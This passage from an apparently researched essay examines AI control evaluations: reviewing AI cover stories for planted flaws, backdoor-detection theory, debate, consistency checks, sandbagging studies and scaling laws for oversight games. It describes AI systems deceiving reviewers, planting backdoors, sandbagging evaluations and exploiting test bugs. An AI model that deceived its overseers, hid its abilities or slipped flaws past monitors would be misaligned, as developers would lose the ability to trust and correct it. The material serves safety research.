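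The reviewer now asks for explanations. Innocent authors give a convincing one 90% of the time, and clumsy liars 10% of the time. Among the changes with convincing explanations, 45 are innocent and five are hostile, so the probability that such a change is hostile falls to 10%. The reviewer is right to feel reassured, because a clumsy liar would probably have failed to explain the finding convincingly.

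An excellent liar also gives a convincing explanation 90% of the time. That leaves 45 innocent and 45 hostile changes with convincing explanations, so the probability that such a change is hostile stays at 50%. A reviewer who knows how good the liar is should learn nothing from the explanation, but one who still expects a clumsy liar will put the probability at 10%, five times too low.

Now suppose the reviewer also tests the main factual claim in each explanation, for example by looking for the other check and trying to get past it. True claims pass this test 95% of the time and false ones 2%.

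| What the reviewer approves | Hostile changes approved, out of 50 | Innocent changes approved, out of 50 | Chance that an approved change is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing explanations, when the liar is clumsy | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| Convincing explanations, when the liar is excellent | 45 | 45 | 50% |
| Convincing explanations that also pass the test, when the liar is excellent | About 1 | About 43 | 2% |

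Better writing does not help a false explanation pass the test. Even if all 50 hostile explanations were convincing, only one would be expected to pass, because false claims pass 2% of the time. That rate depends on the test and the facts, so the reviewer has to choose the test independently of the system. If false claims passed 48% of the time, the rate at which students in Wen and colleagues' study accepted wrong programs, about 22 hostile changes would get through and an approved change would have a 34% chance of being hostile.

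A witness, such as an input that lets an outsider open the file, leaves even less room for explanation, because it proves the program is unsafe whatever the system argues. The system can still claim it made an honest mistake, and the reviewer may never be able to disprove that. But the reviewer can fix the flaw anyway, so this attack fails, even if the cover story protects the system from suspicion and may help it try again.

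A system that writes quickly can make more claims than anyone can check. A typical conversation with Hackenburg and colleagues' unrestricted AI systems contained 37 claims, which would take about three hours to check at five minutes each. The 12 claims from the restricted version would take one hour. A company could therefore limit the length of explanations and disregard claims that nobody can test, such as a statement about why the system preferred one design to another.

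### Measuring the effect of cover stories

None of these experiments measured how much a cover story helps flawed work pass a competent review. A fair test would give reviewers the same flawed work in three versions: with no explanation, with an explanation by a skilled human, and with an explanation by the AI system. Each reviewer would see each piece of work only once, in a randomly chosen version. Reviewers would also judge sound work with honest explanations, because otherwise they could succeed by rejecting everything.

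*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) used part of this design. Its 1,192 participants rated news headlines before and after an AI system gave its verdict on them. Some saw only a wrong verdict, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early language model. Systems that gave deceptive explanations were more convincing than honest ones. But the participants judged headlines, and the study did not compare the AI systems with human liars.

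To measure how well a system explains away evidence, evaluators would show reviewers the suspicious finding and record their decision before and after they read the explanation. The reviewers would work under their usual conditions. The human writers used for comparison would need days rather than minutes, full knowledge of the flaw and a reward for each approval. If the AI system's explanations were much longer, another group of reviewers should see versions of equal length, to separate the effect of skill from the effect of length.

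Scoring would be easy because the evaluators would know which work was flawed and could count how often it was approved. Cover stories therefore do little to undermine the assumption that evaluators recognise every successful attack. The difficulty is finding a stand-in that writes cover stories as well as the system does.

The test would take a lot of reviewers' time but would be feasible. Suppose skilled humans got 30% of the flawed work approved and the AI system got 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, evaluators would need about 350 judgements per version. With three versions and half an hour per judgement, reviewers would spend around 525 hours, not counting time spent on the sound work.

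Software that counts manipulative phrases would be much cheaper, but it could not replace the human decisions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, found that the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behavior. The results also differed between countries and between public policy, finance and health. A company should therefore run its tests with reviewers like its own, on the kind of work it does.

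### A safety case for manipulation

Dassanayake and colleagues' framework shows where such measurements would fit in a safety case. It applies the arguments from inability, control and trustworthiness, in that order, to attacks that manipulate employees.

The inability argument can rest on direct tests or on the system's lack of a necessary skill, such as long-term planning or understanding what other people believe. Direct tests are stronger because a list of necessary skills may overlook some way of succeeding. One suggested standard for direct tests is 99% confidence that the system succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. Meeting it would take about 4,600 consecutive failures per task, each with a human target. The nearly 19,000 conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' study would cover about four tasks.

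For the control argument, the red team usually trains a model to manipulate and tests it on people or small AI models that play the employees. Research ethics may rule out testing blackmail, bribery and threats on people. The safeguards could include employee training and a second AI system that asks the first to back up its claims. To make up for any lack of skill, the red team can receive details of the safeguards and private information about its targets.

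Even so, Dassanayake and colleagues doubt that a red team can provide a bound once systems match human experts. The researchers would then rely on arguments that the systems are trustworthy, but they consider the current evidence for such arguments largely insufficient.

AI systems have now passed that point in text conversation, although Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that the problem is less severe for some kinds of review. When message length and speed were equal, the AI systems were no more persuasive than coached debaters. If experiments with current models confirm this result, a red team of skilled humans might still provide a reasonable bound on the persuasiveness of short written explanations whose claims reviewers can test. A company that lets reviewers settle their doubts in open-ended conversation with the system would find such a bound much harder to defend.

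## Recognising an attack one could not have produced

A reviewer can catch a much better writer's false cover story by testing its main claim, because testing a claim takes less skill than inventing a convincing one. If attacks in general are easier to recognise than to produce, evaluators can score a stand-in attacker that is far more skilled than they are. Otherwise, a stronger stand-in may only produce more attacks that evaluators don't recognise and therefore don't count.

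Everyday examples support the hope that people can recognise an attack they could not have produced. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, notes that a sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost none to check. Jan Leike makes a similar point about code in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding bugs in a large program, but once a model points to a possible bug, they can much more easily tell whether it is real.

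Checking is easiest when there is a witness, meaning evidence that anyone can test quickly. A working exploit is a witness for a software flaw, and a machine-checked proof is a witness for a theorem. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. He had found the proof of this 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers with the company's model Claude. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, the proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Reading it at a line a second for 40 hours a week would take more than two years, but Lean's community certified it as correct the day after its release, following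 several independent checks.

### Why "there is no flaw" is harder to check

Suppose a program decides who may open a file by checking a 16-byte code. If some code lets a stranger open it, anyone who knows that code can prove the flaw with a single test. Proving by testing alone that no such code exists would mean trying all 2¹²⁸ possible codes, which would take about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion codes per second.

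NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. "Does some code let a stranger in?" is in NP, because a code that works is the proof. The class co-NP contains the questions whose "no" answers have such proofs. "Is the program safe against every code?" is in co-NP, because one bad code proves that it isn't. Most researchers believe the two classes differ, which would mean that some true claims of safety have no short proof.

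Some claims of absence have short proofs. For example, there is a short way to prove that a number has no factors except 1 and itself, though it is less obvious than proving the opposite by giving a factor. Developers can also write some programs so that their safety is easy to prove. But a reviewer can't assume that a given program has such a proof, and someone who has planted a flaw in the program can't supply one.

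### The dispute over verification and generation

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people who expect checking a solution to be easier than producing one are thinking of problems in NP, a class defined by having solutions that are easy to check. His counterexample is deciding whether a program ever stops running. Anyone can write a program that stops, but no method can decide for every program whether it will.

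Wentworth's main critic in the comments compared this to ordering a pile of sand at least six inches tall. If the pile is so close to six inches that it is hard to measure, the customer can ask for a taller one. An employer can likewise send back a program whose behavior is unclear. The critic thought ordinary experience was more relevant to delegating work to AI: reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing it, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into committing it.

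Wentworth replied that checking becomes hard when someone is trying to fool the checker, or when a claim covers every possible input. In his view, reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. He added that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure.

The critic largely accepted the point about software but drew a distinction that matters a great deal for control evaluations. It is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security flaw, but usually easy to verify a correct claim that it has one. If the judge can't follow the reasoning, whoever makes the claim can demonstrate the flaw by attacking the program. The critic also looked at entries from a contest for innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out.

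Wentworth was not persuaded, arguing that people would rarely notice hard-to-verify flaws even if they were common. He cited unreliable juries as evidence that people often can't tell when one lawyer has exposed a mistake in another's case. Another commenter answered that juries may go wrong for other reasons, such as unclear instructions. Someone else asked how a company would know it had fixed every flaw, since fixing the ones a model reports doesn't show that none are left.

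Wentworth later traced a wider disagreement with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to the ease of verification. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* attributes to Christiano the view that verifying solutions is generally easy, which would make delegation workable in general. To score an attack in a control evaluation, evaluators only have to confirm that a particular flaw exists, and the critic's argument supports the narrower claim that they can. But the monitor in the same test has to decide whether work contains any flaw at all, so Wentworth's doubts apply fully to the monitor.

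Several commenters suggested that a checker could demand a proof with each program and refuse any without one. A company can do this with ordinary code if it is willing to reject some good work. But evaluators counting successful attacks can't discard an attack just because its author didn't prove that it worked.

### A stand-in that hands over the evidence

Before the safeguards examine its work, a cooperative stand-in records for the evaluators where it planted the flaw, an input that triggers it and what an attacker would gain. The evaluators keep the record sealed until the run is over so that it can't help the monitor. Then they try the input on both the original program and the changed one. If the input lets a stranger open the file only in the changed program, the flaw is real and the stand-in's change introduced it.

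Disclosure by the stand-in can greatly change the measured success rate. Suppose a stand-in plants 200 flaws and 120 get past the safeguards, a true success rate of 60%. If the evaluators can recognise only 12 of the 120 unaided, they will report 6%. If the stand-in supplies a working witness for 114 of them, they will report 57%. A false claim can't inflate the count, because it fails when the evaluators test it. The count can still be too low, as it is here, because six of the flaws have no working witness.

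People who plant flaws for a test have long kept records of them. The contractors in the CriticGPT study, for example, described each bug they inserted. An AI that plants flaws in place of humans can do the same, even for flaws no human could have planted, so evaluators can use a stronger attacker and still score its attacks.

But some harm is too diffuse for any single input to reveal. An AI research assistant could do slightly worse work on every project, so that 45% of its projects succeed instead of 50%, and any one failure could be bad luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, evaluators would need about 1,600 projects with sabotage and 1,600 without. If they had a list of the stand-in's deliberately bad choices, they could repeat the same projects with better choices, but they would still have to estimate an average effect.

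Experts may also disagree about whether an attack did any harm. If a stand-in reports that it recommended the worse of two research plans, some experts may prefer that plan.

Disclosure is least reliable when the stand-in is an untrusted model that may withhold information. If the model in the example disclosed only the 12 flaws that the evaluators would have recognised anyway, the measured success rate would fall back to 6%, and the sealed records would not show that anything was missing.

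### Backdoor detection as a game

Without disclosure, evaluators have to recognise an attack from the work itself. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a mathematical version of this problem. They consider a class *F* of functions that answer 0 or 1 to each input, and a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an original function *f* from *F* and a probability distribution over inputs.
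2. Chance selects one input from that distribution, *x*\*, as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from *F*. It must differ from *f* on the trigger, but a random input may have at most a probability ε of receiving a different answer.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a new random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must decide which it is.

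The defender can read the whole function and see its outputs on random inputs. The class *F* is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some detection method wins against every attacker with probability at least 1 − δ, compared with 1/2 for guessing.

The trigger must be random. An attacker who could choose it would take two functions that differ on a single input and use that input as the trigger, and the defender could not tell which function was the original.

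If the defender has unlimited computing power, the highest confidence it can achieve is

max { ½, 1 − Θ(ε × VC(*F*)) }

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC(*F*), the VC dimension, measures how varied the functions are. It is the size of the largest set of inputs for which *F* contains a function giving every possible pattern of answers. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a summary from the Alignment Research Center, where the research began, notes that for neural networks the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters. If it is one million and the backdoor changes one answer in a billion, ε × VC(*F*) is 0.001 and the defender nearly always wins. If the backdoor may change one answer in a thousand, the product is 1,000 and the attacker can hold the defender to guessing.

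The defender wins by learning how the function normally behaves. It trains a new function on about 1/(5ε) answers from the given function, a sample small enough to have at least an 80% chance of missing every altered answer. It repeats this many times with new samples. If most of the new functions give a different answer from the given function on the given input, the defender concludes that the input is a trigger.

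The exact version of this method is far too slow to run in practice, so Christiano and colleagues also ask what a defender can do in polynomial time, where the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They prove that efficient defence is possible for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. They also prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that efficient defence is impossible for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, because an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing. ARC describes these circuits as essentially as expressive as neural networks.

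Decision trees fall between these results, and the defender can protect them with very little work. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches an endpoint, or leaf. If all inputs are equally likely, a random input reaches a particular leaf at depth *k* with probability 2⁻ᵏ. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance of reaching any leaf at depth 30 or more is therefore below one in a million. If a backdoor changes very few answers, its trigger must reach a very deep leaf in either the original tree or the backdoored one. A randomly chosen trigger is unlikely to reach such a leaf in the original, so it almost certainly reaches one in the backdoored tree. The defender can therefore reject any input that ends at an unusually deep leaf, without learning anything else about the tree.

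The game also describes a flaw in ordinary software if *f* is the sound program, *f*\* the flawed one and *x*\* the input that exposes the flaw. The impossibility result may then look worse than the problem of checking every input, because the defender already has *x*\* and still can't tell that anything is wrong. The defender can't tell because nobody has told them the correct answer for *x*\*. A witness only works when people can recognise the bad outcome once they see it, as in the file example, where everyone agrees that a stranger should not get in.

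ARC adds that a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily tell the two circuits apart. This is a mathematical analogue of disclosure by a cooperative stand-in, because the maker of something may easily be able to supply information that others could not feasibly work out from the finished product.

Christiano and colleagues are mainly interested in models that behave well in training and badly later, but they are cautious about applying their results to such models. A model of this kind would misbehave in situations it identified through its own reasoning, not in response to a random trigger, and training new models to imitate it might reproduce the problem. The researchers see more promise in methods that examine how a function reaches its answer, as the decision-tree method does, but they have few examples of such methods.

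### Checking answers against each other

Judges who don't know the correct answer can still notice when two answers contradict each other. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of passing the group stage. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests models against rules like this one, which specify how the answers to related inputs must be related. When a model's answers break such a rule, at least one of them is wrong.

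Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human, rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Its rating should stay the same if someone rotates a board without pawns, or if a player makes the only legal move. The table shows how often ratings that should have matched differed in the tests.

| Check | Positions | Ratings more than 0.05 apart | Ratings more than 0.5 apart |
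|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Making the engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Making the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | Less than 0.01% |

Large contradictions occurred in only 0.09% of the 200,000 positions, or about 180. A beginner could see that something was wrong in one position from a master-level game, where the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then put the chance at 0% after that move.

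Better play made contradictions less common, but slowly. Letting the engine search eight times as many positions reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that kept adjusting positions to make the contradiction larger found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling.

Consistency checks are promising for disputed judgements because they can show that a model's decisions are unreasonable without anybody knowing the right decision. In one experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it denied bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse.

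Passing the checks is much weaker evidence, because a model can be consistently wrong. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions in several versions, for example with the answer options reordered. Of the 2,014 wrong answers, 1,213 (60%) were highly consistent across versions. Discarding the inconsistent answers reduced the error rate only from 8.7% to 5.8%. Comparing the two models didn't solve the problem either, since they shared 159 consistent errors on questions where chance would produce about 45 shared errors of any kind. These models were presumably trying to answer correctly, whereas a hostile system could plan wrong answers that agreed with each other.

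### Critiques written by models

A critique shows the judge where to look. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues compare a model's ability to generate answers, to discriminate between good and bad ones, and to critique them. They measure all three by the quality of the resulting answers. For generating, they take the average quality of a single answer. For discriminating, the model writes several answers and a model trained to judge them picks the best. For critiquing, a human checks that the critiques are valid, and then they pick the answer with the least severe critique.

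Suppose a model writes a correct program 40% of the time. Picking the best of several attempts raises this to 70% using the discriminator and to 60% using the critiques. The 30-point gap between generating and discriminating means the model can recognise good programs that it doesn't usually write. The 10-point gap between discriminating and critiquing means it also has knowledge that it doesn't put into criticisms a person can confirm.

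Critiquing can also work better than discriminating. On simple tasks such as addition and alphabetical ordering, Saunders and colleagues got better answers by using critiques than by using discriminators. They attribute this partly to the human check, which gave the critiques an advantage, and partly to the discriminators not having fully learned their training labels.

When a model judges attacks in a control evaluation, knowledge it can't express as a critique is of limited use. Evaluators have to trust a low score that comes without a named flaw, but if the model names the flaw and supplies an input that triggers it, they can check the flaw themselves by running the input. Requiring such an input also filters out invented bugs, which were a weakness of CriticGPT. However, a critic that finds no flaw may have missed one.

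### Debate and obfuscated arguments

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed as a safety method in 2018, gives the critic an opponent. Two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers, and a human or a weaker model decides which is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. One system submits a code change, and the other claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. They narrow the dispute to a single step and finally to which version of a software library the company runs, which the judge can look up. If each round halves the part of the argument in dispute, 20 rounds reduce a million steps to one.

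The original theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a problem that arose when people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often make a long argument that both sides knew contained a mistake, though neither could find it. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

A simplified example is factoring the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. A quick test can show that the product isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that it is prime, divide the possible values of the smaller factor into 1,000 ranges and claim that no range contains a factor. Exactly one of the claims about the ranges is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number. A range picked at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the right one, and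 the debaters would then have to repeat the process within that range.

The judge can't reject an argument for being long, because honest arguments can be as long and can also fail if one of many steps is wrong. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust only arguments that are short enough to search for mistakes, or robust enough that only many mistakes would make them wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by changing what the honest debater has to do. One system, the prover, makes an argument and divides it into smaller claims. Its opponent, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true. The prover earns a reward only by choosing a claim whose probability is wrong and saying whether it is too high or too low. If one claim in 100 is false and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each a 1% chance of being false. The prover will then probably choose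 a true claim, for which the estimate is off by only one percentage point, and earn almost nothing, so the estimator can win without finding the mistake.

The method can confirm a true conclusion only if the argument for it is stable. Suppose the answer to each smaller claim changes with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

If two thirds of studies show that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so ρ is 4. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem false. Three of its authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 revision contains the new definition.

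*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun et al., 2026) gives a simpler method with stronger guarantees. The second debater can either win by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, or choose one of the smaller claims to examine. In an argument with *d* levels, one debate exposes a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With five levels and a ρ of 4, this is one chance in 1,024, so about 3,100 debates give a 95% chance of exposing the lie. If each claim in the same argument rests on 99 others, checking everything would mean examining 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, claims. The paper also proves that no method can do fundamentally better without further assumptions about how human judgement works.

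The claim that code has no flaw is about as unstable as a claim can be. Suppose it rests on 1,000 smaller claims, each stating that one function is safe. If one function chosen at random is unsafe, each smaller claim has a 1/1,000 chance of being false, but the conclusion is certainly false. ρ is therefore 1,000, and debate takes no less work than checking every function. A developer could try to make the argument more stable with overlapping tests that each cover many functions. Without such evidence, both methods reject the claim even if it is true, which is safe but not very useful.

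Experiments with human judges are modestly encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for experiments in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Among people who judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Hearing from a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for the wrong answer, didn't help. Groups whose members voted with different weights reached 65.3%.

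Debate had mixed effects on weaker AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could have been due to chance. Evaluators therefore can't assume that replacing human judges with a weaker AI model will preserve the benefits of debate.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would need to rely on debate in a safety case. The human judgements must be good enough, the debaters must avoid obfuscated arguments, and the models must not hold back during training. They don't think a strong case is possible yet. Even a strong case would limit only the share of outputs that are wrong, so they restrict their argument to settings that can tolerate some mistakes. If 0.1% of 10,000 code changes were harmful, ten harmful changes would still get through, and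 one might be enough for an attacker.

Debate is easier to use for scoring a control evaluation. A cooperative stand-in that planted a flaw knows where it is and can argue that the work is flawed, so an obfuscated defence of the code is much less of a threat. For most software flaws, the stand-in could prove its case by providing a witness. Judges would need a debate mainly for attacks that have no witness, such as bad research advice. These may be harder to judge than the factual questions in Carro and colleagues' study, which people judging alone still got wrong 42% of the time after a debate.

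## AI models as stand-ins for the attacker and the judge

When people can't produce an attack or can't tell whether it worked, evaluators can use an AI model instead. They can have the untrusted model attack, or have a weaker trusted model attack and estimate from its results how well a stronger one would do. They can also use a trusted model to judge attacks by people or models.

Asking the untrusted model to play the attacker works only if it tries as hard as it would when pursuing its own goals. Estimating a stronger attacker's skill from a weaker one's works only if the skill improves predictably as models become more capable. A model can serve as judge only if it recognises the attacks that get past the safeguards, and those tend to be the hardest to recognise.

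### Asking the untrusted model to attack

When the untrusted model itself plays the attacker, it has exactly the skills that the evaluation needs to bound, including any superhuman skill at planting subtle flaws, so evaluators don't have to extrapolate. The difficulty is getting the model to use those skills in the test.

A model may do badly because of poor elicitation, such as an unclear prompt, a missing tool, or safety training that makes it refuse. Evaluators can usually fix these problems with more work. Sandbagging is harder to fix because the model is working against them. A scheming model would have a strong reason to sandbag in a control evaluation, since a long run of failed attacks would persuade its developer that the safeguards work.

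A model standing in for the attacker could sandbag only on its strongest kind of attack. If it did its best at the others, it would look like a willing but mediocre attacker, and the evaluators would set the bound too low.

Scores can also be too high. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete software tasks of different lengths. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, such as exploiting bugs in the test environment. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same supporting software. In a control evaluation, counting a success that relied on a bug in the test would overstate the risk, but discarding it could understate the risk, because a model that finds bugs in a test may find others in the real safeguards. The cautious choice is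 to fix the bug and repeat the run.

Asking an untrusted model to attack can be dangerous. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) described an incident during its cyber testing as the clearest real-world case it had seen of risks from autonomy and deception appearing without specific prompting. AISI had given the models internet access, so they had not escaped from a closed environment. It had also disabled the providers' safeguards. Both steps were common practice for measuring a model's maximum ability. Evaluators who want a model's best attack will often have to disable its safeguards too, so they need to contain the stand-in at least as securely as the system they are evaluating.

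### Building models that hold back

Successful sandbagging looks just like inability, so researchers can't easily collect examples of it. Instead, they build models with a hidden ability they already know about. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They measured the full ability with the password, then tried to recover it without the password.

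Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was usually enough to recover most of the hidden ability. One was often enough for tasks that required long answers, such as programming and mathematics, but multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Fine-tuning on one kind of problem also unlocked others, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password. When the researchers lacked good demonstrations but could recognise good answers, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better attempts, often worked too.

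These were small models that had learned to imitate a weaker one and had no goal of their own to protect. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) made the problem harder by training reasoning models to follow deliberate strategies for underperforming on biology and AI research tasks. These models kept their scores low throughout reinforcement learning while performing normally on unrelated tasks. Fine-tuning on ordinary examples of the task still recovered the ability quickly. Monitors and a test that added random noise to the model's parameters could also detect the underperformance.

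Jang and colleagues also examined leading models that nobody had trained to underperform. When given enough information about their training, some reasoned explicitly about underperforming. The researchers concluded that these models could think of such a plan but lacked the inclination to act on it. This is mildly reassuring about the models of early 2026, but further training can change a model's inclinations.

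In both experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could identify such models without being told. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The investigators spent 160 person-hours questioning the models and examining their internal activity, and classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, which is still slightly worse than guessing.

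Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored every sandbagging model's full performance. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

That weakness matters less in a control evaluation, where the evaluators want the model's best attack and don't need to know why it did badly before. If fine-tuning improves the attacks, they can use the fine-tuned model as the stand-in. At worst, it will be somewhat stronger than the real system, which makes the bound more conservative.

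Greenblatt and colleagues found that training a model on one task often brought out its ability at another. But in Taylor and colleagues' later experiment, training on demonstrations of tasks the models weren't sandbagging failed to restore performance on the sandbagged tasks. The later result is probably the better guide to a hostile system, because the red team built the models to defeat the investigators. Evaluators therefore can't assume that training a model on attacks people can demonstrate will also bring out attacks that people can't demonstrate.

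Researchers can also look for sandbagging inside the model. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) studied three small models and four ways of making them sandbag. Its account of how the models represented the intention to sandbag correctly predicted where a single change to their internal activity would restore full ability. Researchers have also trained probes, simple programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites evidence that probes give different results for different models and generalise poorly from one kind of deception to another. Nobody knows whether sandbagging that a model developed for its own reasons would look the same inside as sandbagging that researchers trained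 into it.

Evaluators can also test for the inclination to sandbag. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test in which a model answers ordinary data-analysis questions after reading that they belong to an assessment of whether it could falsify research. The researchers train the model further so that it believes this. If it then performs below its ability, it is inclined to sandbag. The test works because the questions are harmless and the model's ability to answer them is easy to establish. The test can't measure how much ability the same model would hide in a real attack.

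### Skills that nobody can demonstrate

When evaluators need a stand-in with a narrow superhuman skill, a trusted model may not have that skill. The untrusted model may have it, but evaluators can't count on that model to try the way they can count on a trusted one.

Good demonstrations are the most reliable remedy for sandbagging in these experiments. But no human can demonstrate a superhuman skill, and the only model that can may be the one suspected of sandbagging. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable for this reason.

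When the researchers fine-tuned the locked models on answers from a weaker model, the locked models did better than the weaker model but did not regain their full ability. Good demonstrations also failed to restore full performance in writing critiques of faulty code. The researchers think this was because the hidden skill had come from reinforcement learning, which had taken it beyond anything in the demonstrations. Developers now use reinforcement learning widely, so the same could easily be true of a superhuman skill at attacking.

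Partial success in eliciting a model's abilities could mislead evaluators. Suppose a model that can succeed in 60% of its attacks succeeds in only 2% of the test runs. The evaluators fine-tune it on the best attacks that human experts can produce, and its success rate rises to 25%. That is more than ten times the original rate and higher than the experts' own, so the evaluators might reasonably believe they had reached the model's limit.

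Reinforcement learning needs a way to recognise success, such as a witness, but it doesn't need demonstrations. It could therefore bring out attacks that people can confirm but can't produce, provided the model doesn't resist. Jang and colleagues' models did resist, although monitors detected it. If a model's attacks fail to improve during reinforcement learning and the monitors find nothing suspicious, that is some evidence that the model lacks the skill. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the same monitors would detect a more capable model holding back. For attacks that people can neither produce nor recognise, evaluators have no demonstrations to train on and no reliable way to reward success.

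### Extrapolating from weaker attackers

A developer can avoid the question of effort by having trusted models attack and estimating how much better the untrusted model would be. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for making such estimates. The researchers had 14 language models play games in which an attacker tries to defeat oversight and an overseer tries to stop the attacker. They measured the models' general ability by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They then fitted the Elo formula to the game results to give each model two ratings per game, one as attacker and one as overseer.

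Their model of how the ratings are related has two flat parts joined by a slope. If *g* is a model's general rating, its rating at a particular task is

*E*(*g*) = *E*₁ when *g* ≤ *g*₁

*E*(*g*) = *E*₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁) when *g*₁ < *g* < *g*₂

*E*(*g*) = *E*₂ when *g* ≥ *g*₂

Below *g*₁, the model is not capable enough to do the task, and small improvements in general ability make no difference. Above *g*₂, more general ability adds no further skill, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. In between, each extra point of general ability adds α points of skill at the task.

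The value of α can matter as much as the gap in general ability. Suppose an attacker and an overseer would be evenly matched if they had the same general ability, but the attacker's general rating is 200 points higher. If its skill at the attack rises at the same rate as its general ability, its lead in the game is also 200 points, and the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(200/400)) ≈ 24%

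If its skill rises twice as fast, its lead is 400 points and the overseer wins about 9% of the time.

The game most relevant to control evaluations was Backdoor Code. The attacker altered a short competition program so that it still passed its original tests but gave a wrong answer to one input, which the attacker had to name. The overseer then inspected the program. The attacker won if the backdoor worked and the overseer failed to flag it. Attackers' ratings rose more steeply with general ability than overseers' did, which is a bad sign for oversight.

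The stronger attackers were more likely to produce a backdoor that worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the overseer than those of weaker models. Engels and colleagues add that the backdoors were often obvious to humans. The steep slope therefore mostly reflected programming ability, and the game provided little evidence about a superhuman skill at subtlety.

Combining the two abilities in one rating can make a forecast too high or too low. Suppose the share of an attacker's backdoors that work rises from 30% to 90% between two models, while half of the working ones escape notice in both cases. The success rate rises from 15% to 45%, a gain of about 266 rating points. Another gain of the same size would bring it to 79%, but success can't exceed 50% unless the backdoors also become harder to notice. A forecaster who tracked the two abilities separately would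 predict at most 50%. That forecast would be far too low for the first model that learned to hide its backdoors better. If 95% worked and 90% of those escaped notice, the model would succeed 86% of the time.

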